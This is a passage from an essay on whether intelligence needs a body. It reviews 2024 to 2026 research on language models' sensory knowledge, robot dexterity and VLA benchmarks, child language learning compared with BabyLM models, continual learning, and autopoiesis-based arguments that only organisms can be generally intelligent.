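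A later experiment improved a model's sensory ratings without giving it any new senses. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of English words. They then compared which words the model treated as similar with which words people did, and found that the correlation had risen from 0.192 to 0.724. When they trained the model on Dutch ratings instead, the correlation for English words still reached 0.577, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. But a version trained on questions and answers improved much less at giving ratings, so part of the gain was probably skill at this particular task. The experiment suggests that the original model lacked information about how people experience things, and that it could acquire some of that information without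 a body, from ratings supplied by people with senses.

Even when a model has such information, it may not use it as a person would. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". People tend to mention feelings and bodily states, but the models did so less often and gave more words that are merely associated with the noun. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, against an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people, and larger models did no better. When the models were asked to rate nouns directly for qualities such as emotion and touch, the best correlation was about 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better.

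All three sets of ratings measure how closely a model resembles people, so they are relevant to Dreyfus's prediction that a network without a human body would not generalise as humans do. The lists of properties give that prediction some support. But a model that associates "justice" with courts rather than anger may still give sound legal advice.

### Moravec's paradox

If Chalmers is right, a lack of senses should matter least in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch introduced the tier in 2025, AI models could solve only a few of its problems, but they have since solved far more. Solving such problems does not require a robot's body, let alone a living one, so the capability claim is false for this kind of mathematics, though it may be true for other things.

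Robots still struggle with tasks that small children manage. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports tests of π0.5, a robot-control model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model succeeded every time at taking meat off a grill and putting wine in a rack, but never at placing cups or putting a shape into a shape sorter, although it had trained on both.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in 1988, observing that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, and hard or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things well without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not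 very good at it.

This explanation has the same weakness as Brooks's argument from how long abilities took to evolve, because differences in the available data may explain as much. People have written down mathematics for thousands of years, but they have rarely recorded how hard their fingers press on a cup. A computer can also check many mathematical answers in a moment, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems, whereas a robot that practises with real cups has to pick each one up.

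### Brooks on touch

Brooks himself now accepts that language models succeeded without the experience of the world that researchers had expected them to need. But in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he criticised companies that hope to teach robots manual skills by showing them videos of people. Tesla, for example, has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up, and trains its Optimus robot to copy their movements.

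These companies expect large amounts of data to work for hands as it did for speech, images and text. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers had prepared the data to suit the task. Speech systems divide sound into short slices and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image systems arrange the camera's signal in a grid and look for the same patterns everywhere in it, an idea that came from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models start from writing, which people invented to convey language to readers elsewhere. Nothing comparable exists for touch, because nobody has developed a general way to record it, send it and play it back.

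Brooks then argues that people rely heavily on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a Swedish physiologist. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb, and she fumbles and drops matches and takes four times as long to light one.

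The second video supports Brooks only in part, because the woman did light the match. She could still see it and feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. She had also learned to light matches with normal fingers. Touch made the task much quicker and may have been essential for learning it, but two videos of one person can't show that it was.

Brooks also thinks robot hands are inadequate. The usual one is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. He says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work, and he concludes that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Scientific American reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had told journalists six months earlier that the problem was only a few years from a solution. Both men have a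 commercial interest, since Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots and Nvidia sells the chips that train and run robots.

The strength of Brooks's argument depends on the chore. His colleague Benjie Holson, whom he quotes, points out that a robot whose hand only opens and closes, with a precision of one to three centimetres, can fold towels because it can see whether it is holding the cloth. Holson has also listed tasks that any eight-year-old can do but that would be much harder for a robot, such as hanging up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out and fastening at least one button, or cleaning peanut butter off its own hand.

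### Unfamiliar tasks in 2026

Many of the newest robots run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce commands for the robot's motors. Engineers usually start with a model that has already learned from text and images, then train it on recordings of robots at work. The earlier training helps the model learn to control a robot, which gives some support to Chalmers's argument that a language model's knowledge of facts is not very different from the practical skill of a model that controls a body.

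*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports some of the best results, for a model called VLAct that its developers tested on real robot arms with ten attempts at each task. On short, familiar tasks, VLAct succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for a similar model without the extra training. On longer tasks that differed from its training, it scored 82.5% and the other model scored 47.5%. In the hardest version of these longer tasks, the researchers replaced every object with a kind the robot had not trained on, such as a toy chicken or a pepper. The scores on longer tasks include partial credit, so they are higher than the share of tasks the robot finished. For example, a robot that cleared two of three things from a table would earn two-thirds of a point.

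Other tests gave much lower figures. *Embodied Interpretability* puts π0.5's average on unfamiliar tasks at 24%. In some attempts it turned off a light and closed a microwave, but it also failed at closing a laptop and putting an umbrella in a stand. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a cheap, standard set-up that lets different laboratories repeat the same tests with a real robot. In those tests, ACT, an older method that learns movements from demonstrations, succeeded in 18% of attempts under familiar conditions and 8% under changed ones. These percentages depend too much on the choice of tasks to be used to rank the models, but in both sets of results robots failed far more often than people would.

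More recordings help but have not solved the problem. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements, which would take one robot over eleven years of continuous work. The model succeeded 57.4% of the time on RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated household tasks, beating the previous best by 10.8 percentage points. Its largest gains were on unfamiliar combinations of tasks.

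A real home would add clutter, poor light and people who move things. Brooks observes that the rooms in one humanoid company's publicity videos are tidier than most people's homes. The closest thing to a test in unfamiliar buildings measures navigation rather than object handling. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports results on two simulated tests in which a robot follows written directions through places that were not in its training data. The robot reached the goal in 57.5% of attempts on one test and 59.6% on the other. On the first test, it came close enough to succeed at some point in 69% of attempts, so in about one attempt in nine it got close enough but did not stop there.

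### Missing bodies, missing data or poor hands

A robot might fail to place a cup because its hand is too clumsy or can't feel the cup. It might also have learned from too few recordings, or from recordings that leave out something important, such as touch. A third possibility is that recordings are never enough, because a system has to learn by acting with its own body. The robot already has sensors and motors, so this third explanation must require something more, either the robot's own history of acting or perhaps a living body.

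A skilled person can test the hand by controlling the robot with the same cameras and grippers the model uses. If the person can place the cup, the hand is good enough and the fault lies in what the model has learned. If the person fails, better training will probably not help until someone builds a better hand. Robots have already passed this test for folding towels, since operators produce many of the training examples by controlling the robot. Operators would probably do worse at Holson's harder tasks, because they get little or no sense of what the robot's fingers are touching.

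Several results from 2026 suggest that robots are limited by their learning rather than their hands. VLAct beat another model by 35 percentage points on the same tasks, and only their training explains the difference. A laptop lid is no harder to push than a microwave door, and following directions through a building requires no hands. In the clearest case, *Colosseum V2* (2026) changed the wording of instructions to π0.5 while the model controlled two arms. Relative to its normal value, the success rate fell by 63.6% when the instructions were rephrased without changing their meaning, and by 91.2% when they were replaced with random words. A better hand would not have helped, and a person controlling the same arms would hardly have noticed the rephrasing. ACT's success rate barely fell, probably because it does not use the instructions.

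It is less clear what kind of data is missing. If Brooks is right, another 100,000 hours of video will do little for tasks that depend on touch. A group at MIT led by Pulkit Agrawal has built a device that could help settle this. The operator wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it, and sensors in the robot's fingers record contact while the operator works. Researchers could train two models on the same demonstrations, one with the touch recordings and one without. If the model without them did just as well on unfamiliar tasks such as lighting matches and fastening buttons, Brooks would be wrong about touch. If it did much worse, companies that rely on video alone could not fix the shortfall by collecting more video.

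Researchers could test whether a system has to act for itself by taking two identical robots and letting only one choose its actions. The other would receive a recording of everything the first robot sensed and every motor command it sent. If the second robot could then do the same tasks equally well, a body would help learning mainly by collecting data, as Beaulieu and Kriegman suggest. If it still did worse no matter how many recordings it received, choosing one's own actions would contribute something that recordings lack. Ordinary observation of children can't separate the effect of choosing an action from the effect of the data it produces, because a child who decides to pick up a cup also sees it, feels its weight and finds out what happens when it drops.

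## Development: the child as a model for machine intelligence

As a child develops, its body, senses and abilities change together, and each change affects what it can learn next. Learning, in the narrow sense, changes only what a system knows or can do, while its body and senses stay the same. Sheya and Smith (2010) give the example of a baby playing with a rattle, which it can do only once it is able to hold one. By repeating the same movements, the baby learns to control its arm, finds out which movements bring the rattle into view, and connects what it does with what it sees and hears.

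### Turing's child machine

In a 1948 report, Alan Turing considered building a thinking machine by replacing every part of a man with machinery, including cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. The machine would have to "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself, which he thought would seriously endanger ordinary citizens. Even then, it would have no contact with food, sex or sport. Turing called this probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical. He preferred to start with a brain that had little or no body. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive thing such a machine might do, but suspected that it depended too much on senses and movement to be feasible. Language models have since made it feasible, at least for written language.

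Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated that programming an adult mind directly would take about sixty people fifty years. He suggested programming a child's mind instead and educating it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, the changes to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to correct it.

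Turing proposed teaching the machine partly through rewards and punishments, but these convey very little information, so the teacher would also need a language for giving it orders. He did not think legs or eyes were essential. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education requires only some means of two-way communication. The example is weaker than it seems, because Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old and could still walk and handle things afterwards.

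Turing's machine would learn, but it would not develop in the sense used here. Its memory would fill up during its education, but its senses and limbs, if it had any, would stay the same. Its structure would change only when the experimenter redesigned it.

### Six lessons from babies

The psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser think that much of what Turing expected a teacher to provide comes from the child's own development. *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (Smith and Gasser, 2005) gives six pieces of advice to people who build intelligent machines. The machine should have several senses, develop in steps, live in a physical world, explore it without a fixed goal, grow up among more experienced partners, and learn a language.

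Smith and Gasser illustrate the value of several senses with an experiment on transparency. If someone puts a toy under a box that is open on one side, nine-month-olds retrieve it more easily when the box is opaque. When the box is transparent, they reach straight for the toy and hit the plastic. Researchers gave eight-month-olds either transparent or opaque buckets to play with at home. A month later, the babies who had played with transparent buckets quickly found the opening in a transparent box, and the others did not. Smith and Gasser think that touching the buckets taught the babies to recognise transparent surfaces by sight.

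Evidence for developing in steps comes from a hiding game. An experimenter hides a toy several times at place A, where the baby finds it, and then hides it at place B in full view. Babies of eight to ten months usually still reach for A. They stop making this mistake at about the time they start to move around by themselves. When researchers put babies who could not yet crawl into wheeled walkers, they began to search correctly earlier than usual. The order of development matters in other animals too. Opening a kitten's eyes early, for example, disrupts the development of its sense of smell.

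The physical world can also make a problem easier. In another experiment, a toddler plays with one object on the right of a table and another on the left. The experimenter removes both, draws the child's attention to the empty space on the right, and says "dax". Children take "dax" to be the name of the object that was there. Smith and Gasser argue that they do this by connecting the word with the place and the place with the object, rather than by reasoning about what the speaker meant.

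Babies also find their own ways of solving a problem. Researchers followed four babies for three months as they learned to reach. Some hardly lifted their arms and had to become more active, while others flailed and had to calm down. Each baby sometimes touched a toy by accident and repeated the movements that had worked, and all four ended up reaching in much the same way. Parents also help, for instance by stretching the word "pull" for as long as they are pulling out a tape measure. Children learn their first words slowly, but at 18 to 20 months most begin to add four to nine a day. Smith and Gasser suggest that by then children have learned from earlier words that solid objects with the same name usually have the same shape.

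Developmental robotics tries to build these ideas into machines. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner put a robot dog on a baby's play mat with objects it could bite or hit. Its program predicted the result of each action and favoured actions for which its predictions were improving fastest. The robot therefore turned away from actions whose results it could already predict or could not learn to predict, and it moved on to more complicated ones without anyone setting it a task. In 2015 Anthony Morse, Smith and colleagues gave a version of the "dax" task to iCub, a child-sized humanoid. Their program linked words to objects through the robot's posture, and the robot failed if its posture changed between seeing the object and hearing the word. They then tested 16-month-olds and found that changing from sitting to standing disrupted them too.

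The infant test supports Smith and Gasser's account of how toddlers use space, because the robot's failure predicted the test's result. But robots of this kind have learned only a few words and simple movements. None has developed anything like the abilities of a capable adult, and the most capable robots of 2026 learn mainly from large sets of recordings.

### The argument from children's efficiency

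The developmental approach suggests that children can learn from little data because they act on the world and because their bodies and abilities grow. If so, machines that neither act nor grow will continue to need far more data than children, or to fail when conditions change.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else can replace acting and growing. It is also weaker than the capability claim, because an inefficient learner may still learn everything it needs given enough data. And a robot could act and grow while people charged and repaired it, so the argument gives no reason to think that intelligence requires a self-maintaining body.

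### How much language a child needs

Children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words, according to Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. The companies behind the leading language models rarely publish how much text they use, but Alibaba reported training Qwen3, a family of models from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word, so this is roughly

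36 × 10¹² × 0.75 = 27 × 10¹² words,

or 540,000 times what the child has heard. At 10 million words a year, a child would need 2.7 million years to hear them all. Turing had assumed that educating a machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because Qwen3 also learned 119 languages and dialects and a lot of science and programming that no five-year-old knows. The ratio also leaves out everything the child sees. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes. That is about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly fifty times the text used to train the largest language models. Much of this visual data is repetitive, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. Children born blind also learn to talk, so vision can't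 be the whole explanation for why children need so few words.

A fairer comparison trains a model on about as many words as a child encounters and tests it on something children learn. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits models to 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese, but most results so far are for English. The usual grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence, so guessing would score 50%.

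In Bazin and colleagues' review, the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and the combined judgements of 20 people reach 96%. So a model can learn most of this grammar from about as many words as a child hears, and the gap is far smaller than a factor of 540,000.

Models do worse on the constructions that linguists find most interesting. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker must move the second "is" to the front, even though the first one is nearer. Children learn to do this. Researchers retrained GPT-2, an older language model, for these experiments. It did hardly better than chance on such questions, whether it was trained on 10 million or 50 million words. On a wider set of such constructions, it scored 65% after training on 10 million words.

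The BabyLM scores also overstate how well the models compare with children. Most of the models go through their text several times, up to ten under the current rules, whereas a child hears each remark once. A third of the training text for GPT-BERT, the highest-scoring model, came from educational web pages, and another third came from a collection written by a larger language model. Only about 10% was speech addressed to children. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude that models can learn robust facts about language from a human-sized amount of text, but not yet in a way that is plausible for a child.

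### Testing the lessons on text

Several BabyLM teams tried to improve their models by imitating a child's circumstances. Many sorted the text from easy to difficult, for example by sentence length, but this did not consistently help. The order had a substantial effect when it depended on the model's own state, for example when texts were ranked by how much they influenced the model's predictions early in training. This approach is closer to Smith and Gasser's view that the order of a child's experiences comes from the child's own development, not from a teacher's plan.

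Interaction and additional senses have so far helped less. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models that wrote text and learned from a larger model's corrections generally scored lower than models that only read. Models trained on images as well as text were also disappointing, and in 2024 none of the image-and-text entries beat the organisers' baseline models. These results are evidence against simple ways of copying childhood. But looking at captioned photographs is a poor substitute for playing with objects, so we can infer little from them about a learner that can act on its surroundings.

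GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same on the BLiMP grammar benchmark as models trained on Wikipedia. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites work that found no consistent advantage for speech addressed to children in English, French or German. Bazin and colleagues infer that these models do not learn as children do, because a realistic model of a child should be affected by how people talk to it. This difference may not matter to engineers who only want a data-efficient model.

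### What evolution may have supplied

A child's efficiency could also be inherited. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences children hear are compatible with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one. He concluded that they must be born with knowledge that rules out most of the others. Some researchers have claimed that language models refute him because they learn grammar without it. Bazin and colleagues reply that the models still need far more text than a child encounters to reach consistently high scores. They add that this doesn't prove Chomsky right, since some other model might succeed with less.

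Inheritance can replace practice in some cases. A foal stands and walks within hours of birth, with very little opportunity to learn. But genes can hold only a limited amount of detail. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, or two bits, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. The brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to specify one by one. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. Children therefore can't inherit anything like a trained model's store of facts, but they could inherit a good way of learning, with a tendency to attend to faces and voices and perhaps to prefer some kinds of grammar.

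Engineers can make such changes to a machine, as Turing expected when he compared its structure to hereditary material. In the third BabyLM Challenge, the most successful entries altered the structure of the model or the task it trained on. Sorting the training text was more popular but less effective. If inheritance explains much of a child's efficiency, designers might reproduce that efficiency in a machine that neither moves nor grows. Nobody knows how much inheritance explains, because every child who learns to talk has both inherited a human brain and spent years acting in the world.

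### Learning from one child's recordings

The most direct test of whether a learner must act for itself is *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which trained a model on recordings from a camera that a child called Sam wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking life, and took from it 600,000 still images and 37,500 transcribed remarks. The model converted each image and remark into a list of numbers. Training made the lists for an image and a remark more alike if the two came from the same moment, and less alike if they did not.

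The researchers then gave the model a word and four pictures, much as psychologists test small children. On 22 everyday concepts, with pictures from Sam's recordings, it chose correctly 61.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A new model trained on shuffled data, in which the remarks no longer matched the images, scored 26.7%. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%. Scientific American quotes the study's senior author, Brenden Lake, as saying that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise.

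This is true of some nouns in familiar surroundings. When the pictures showed new objects from 64 categories on a white background, the model's score fell to 34.7%, while CLIP scored 99.4%. The model also failed to learn "hand" properly. Sam's parents mostly used the word when he was playing with sand, so the model associated it with pictures of sand. A child who has hands and hears "give me your hand" has other ways to learn what the word means. Vong and colleagues add that still images probably make verbs hard to learn, and that transcripts remove intonation but show the model where each word begins and ends, which a baby has to work out.

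The study shows that a system can learn the names of things without acting for itself. But the model learned from data that an active child had collected, so the study doesn't show that action is unnecessary. Sam turned his head towards things, picked them up and held them in view, and his parents talked about what interested him.

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein ran an experiment that separated the effects of acting from those of watching. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten walked around the drum in a harness, and a system of bars moved the other in a basket the same way, so both saw much the same thing. The kittens that had walked soon put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and they avoided an apparent drop. The kittens that had only ridden did neither until they had spent two days moving freely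 in the light.

This supports the view that some skills depend on action, but it doesn't show that the learner has to choose the action. The kitten in the basket couldn't learn how its own steps changed what it saw, whereas the passive robot in the two-robot test proposed earlier would have that information. Learners therefore seem to need data about movement to acquire movement skills, and video alone does not provide it. They may need much less to learn the names of objects.

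### Networks that stop learning

Children keep learning as they grow, while engineers usually train a neural network once and then stop. Continual learning means continuing to update a model's parameters from new experience without losing old skills or the ability to learn. Losing old skills is the better-known of the two problems. A network trained only on a new task often gets worse at earlier ones because it uses the same parameters for both.

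Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues studied the other problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a network to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs, then gave it a new pair, and so on for thousands of tasks. They tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs did not lower its score. The tasks did not get harder on average, but the network became worse at learning them. Its accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about the accuracy of a much simpler network with no hidden layers.

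A new network starts with small random parameters, so its internal units respond in many different ways, and training can strengthen the useful ones. After long training, many units in Dohare and colleagues' networks responded to nothing or duplicated one another, and some parameters had grown very large, leaving less variety for further training to build on. The researchers' remedy, called continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a small fraction of the least useful units with new, randomly set ones, and protects recent replacements until they have had time to become useful. With this method, the network kept learning new pairs without the decline.

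The result supports part of the argument from development, since ordinary training did produce a brittle learner and a kind of renewal fixed it. But the renewal happened entirely in software and required neither a growing body nor any action. Children also lose some of their ability to learn as they grow up; adults, for example, struggle to acquire a new accent. The networks in these experiments were small compared with a large language model, and it is uncertain how severe the effect would be in a large model trained for years.

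For language models, forgetting is the more immediate difficulty. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught new facts to a small language model and then tested it on questions it could answer before. After ordinary training, its score on the old questions fell by 89%. When they changed only a few parameters, chosen because the model used them much more for the new facts than for other text, the score fell by 11%. The model learned the new facts equally well with both methods. Even an 11% loss would add up, though, if it happened after every round of training.

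In late 2026, chatbots and software agents therefore still adapt mostly through in-context learning, which means adjusting to information in the model's input or memory while its parameters stay unchanged. An agent that makes a mistake can write itself a note and read it before the next attempt, and its developers can later train a new version on records of its work. In-context learning works well for facts and instructions, but less well for skills that take long practice, such as fastening a button, because reading a note about how to do it can't replace doing it many times.

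In-context learning also depends on far more language than children receive. Charpentier and colleagues tried to test BabyLM models by giving them instructions instead of further training, but found that the models had been trained on too little data to learn reliably from their input. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 40 to 75 times as many as the words a child has heard by the age of five.

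## Self-production and the argument that only organisms are agents

Children choose much of their own experience, whereas engineers usually decide what a neural network learns from and what counts as success. Some biologists trace this difference to the way organisms produce their own bodies. Like Bruiger, they think only a system that makes itself has its own goals. A few also assert that nothing can be generally intelligent without such goals, which Bruiger only suspects.

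### How a cell makes itself

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, characterised living things by their organisation instead of their ingredients. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, including a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, and those components carry out the processes.

A bacterium is a good example. Its genes specify the order of the amino acids in its proteins. Ribosomes, large molecular machines, read copies of the genes and join amino acids into chains. The chains fold into working shapes, and many become enzymes, proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions. Some enzymes turn food into amino acids for the next proteins, and others build the fatty molecules that assemble into the cell's membrane. The membrane holds the enzymes together, while proteins embedded in it let in nutrients, expel waste and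 control the balance of salts inside. If that balance fails, new protein chains don't fold properly, and the cell soon runs out of working enzymes. The cell also makes the parts of its ribosomes in this way.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, stresses that protein folding depends on the physical state of the whole cell and is not encoded in the genes. The folded proteins in turn help to maintain that state. He contrasts this with a computer, whose designers keep software and hardware as separate as they can so that one machine can run any program.

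Biologists in this tradition call enzymes and membranes constraints. A constraint steers a process without changing while the process runs. For example, an enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out unaltered. A system has organisational closure if each of its constraints depends on another constraint in the system and helps to produce at least one other. The cell is closed only in this sense, since it would die without food and somewhere to release heat and waste.

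### Rosen's loop

In *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos group autopoiesis with other theories of biological autonomy. The mathematical biologist Robert Rosen had already published a related idea, metabolism-repair systems, in 1958.

Rosen started with metabolism, *f*, which turns raw materials *A* into products *B*. The enzymes that do this wear out, so the organism needs a second process, Φ, that uses the products to make *f* again. Rosen called this repair. But whatever carries out Φ wears out too, so a third process, β, has to make Φ. If β then needed a fourth process to make it, and so on, the organism would need infinitely many. Rosen avoided this by letting the products of metabolism do the work of β. In words, the diagram is:

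- *f* turns *A* into *B*;
- Φ turns *B* into *f*;
- β turns *f* into Φ;
- *B* supplies β.

The last line has a mathematical basis. Each possible repair process Φ makes some metabolism, *f* = Φ(*b*), from a particular product *b*. If no two possible repair processes make the same *f* from *b*, then *b* gives a rule for working back from *f* to Φ, and that rule is β. Only the raw materials then come from outside, and the system makes everything that does any making. This is Rosen's version of organisational closure. The mathematics does not show whether real cells meet the condition.

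### A flame, a virus, a factory and a simulated cell

A candle flame keeps itself going as long as it has wax and air. Its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick and turns to vapour, and the hot gas rising from the flame draws in fresh oxygen. But the flame doesn't make the wick or the wax, and it has no membrane. Jaeger groups flames with hurricanes and eddies, which organise themselves but don't build the constraints that direct them.

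A virus has a boundary and carries genes for the boundary's proteins, but it needs a cell's ribosomes to make them. It makes nothing outside a cell, so it is not autopoietic, even though it evolves by natural selection.

A car factory makes cars, while other factories make its robots and presses. The *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, a glossary of the theory, uses the word "allopoiesis" for systems like this, whose operation results in something other than their own upkeep. A factory that also made its own machines, walls and spare parts would come much closer to autopoiesis, because the definition doesn't mention carbon or cells.

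The simulated cell is the hardest of these cases, and Varela and colleagues built one. In their program, particles move around a grid. A catalyst joins pairs of simple particles into links, and the links join into a chain that can close around the catalyst. Simple particles can pass through the chain, but links and the catalyst can't. Occasionally a link in the chain falls apart, and a spare link from inside drifts into the gap and closes it. Nothing in the program makes the catalyst, which never wears out, so the loop of self-production is less complete than a bacterium's. The loop is also delicate. In 1997 Barry McMullin and Varela found that a program written from the published description didn't work, because the spare links stuck to one another and none were free for repairs. The original program had a rule that prevented this, but the paper didn't mention it.

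Varela and colleagues presented their simulation as a minimal case of autopoiesis, but that does not make it alive. According to an online *Tutorial* on the theory, a living system has to be autopoietic in physical space. The simulated cell maintains a boundary only on a grid, and the computer running it still wears out.

### The argument about general intelligence

Jaeger takes seven marks of general intelligence from the computer scientist Herbert Roitblat: reasoning, problem solving, learning, using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguous or ill-defined situations, and creating new representations of what one knows. Jaeger thinks that only the first three can be formalised (turned into exact rules) and that AI research deals only with those three.

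He had already made much of the case with a computer scientist and a theoretical biologist, in Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. Together the two papers give this argument:

1. Organisms make themselves, so they have goals of their own.
2. General intelligence requires setting goals and handling ill-defined problems.
3. An algorithm receives its goals, and a fully defined world, from people.
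4. So an algorithm can't be generally intelligent.

The goals in the first premise do not require a mind. A bacterium's first goal, which no one set for it, is to go on existing. It swims towards food because evolution has given it mechanisms that serve this goal.

For the second premise, Roli and colleagues rely on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to an agent. An engine block is meant to drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, and its corners can crack coconuts. They argue that nobody could list all its uses in advance, and that one use does not follow from another. Someone who knows that the block can hold down paper can't deduce from this that it can crack a coconut.

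The third premise is that an algorithm can only deduce. It could find the coconut trick if its programmers had told it that the block has hard corners and that hard corners break coconuts, but then the programmers would have made the discovery. Roli and colleagues think a robot body would not help. A robot might bump into the block and register it as hard and sharp, but it could not tell that this matters for opening coconuts and that the block's slight shift to the left does not.

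Jaeger describes this as the difference between a small world and a large one, terms he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a starting point, a target and a definite set of steps to search. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and an organism has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. This is close to Dreyfus's argument about relevance, but Jaeger applies it to trained neural networks as well as written rules.

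### Whether an algorithm's world is fully defined

Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that neural networks find patterns nobody specified. They reply that people still choose the form of the data and the measure of success, and so implicitly determine what the network can find. They similarly argue that when a chess program's moves surprise its programmers, the moves still follow from the program and are surprising only because people can't calculate as far ahead.

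The weak step in the argument is the one from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them". A program doesn't need a list of all English sentences to write a new one. English had its 26 letters long before anyone thought of a laser, and those letters were enough to describe it. A language model likewise has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, but those tokens can describe any use of an engine block that a person can describe. The model may fail to find a use because it lacks knowledge or searches poorly, but its vocabulary does not rule that use out.

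Jaeger would answer, like Bender and Koller, that strings of tokens mean something only to the people who read them. But a robot that follows the description will break the coconut whether or not that is true.

Roli and colleagues also appeal to animal behavior, such as that of New Caledonian crows, which solve puzzles by using several objects in turn. These birds clearly improvise, but a scientist watching one sees only the solution, which doesn't rule out that an algorithm could have produced it.

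Simulations of evolution provide a different kind of evidence. In Avida, for example, digital creatures compete for resources, and some evolve into predators or parasites. According to Roli and colleagues, all such simulations eventually get stuck at a certain level of complexity, which they attribute to the creatures' lack of agency. The result fits their theory, but simulated worlds are also tiny and uniform compared with the Earth and have run for much less time. These differences might explain the result just as well.

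Problems of common sense and ambiguity have proved easier for machines than Jaeger's list implies. In the early 2010s the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the machine has to say what "it" refers to. This is easy for anyone who knows about trophies and suitcases. By about 2020, language models answered some 90% of such questions correctly. Several researchers who reviewed these results, including Levesque's collaborators, did not accept that the models had common sense. Still, the models ran on computers that follow exact rules, and they did something that Jaeger thinks nobody can reduce to such rules.

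### Whether goals require self-production

A modest definition of a goal would be an outcome that a system reliably works towards, changing its methods when something gets in the way. A chess program has a goal in this sense. Jaeger finds the definition too weak, because the program always acts on behalf of somebody else. For him, where a goal comes from matters as well as how the system pursues it.

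Self-production explains why a bacterium looks for food better than it explains why a honeybee stings a bear and dies. In a footnote, Jaeger explains most such cases by the benefit to the animal's relatives and treats human suicide as a curious exception. But if a bee dies for its colony, its goal came from natural selection, which favoured colonies whose bees sting, and not from the bee's own upkeep. Human goals can have even less to do with survival, and people often get them from others. A woman who took up mathematics because her father insisted may now want to prove a theorem as much as anyone does.

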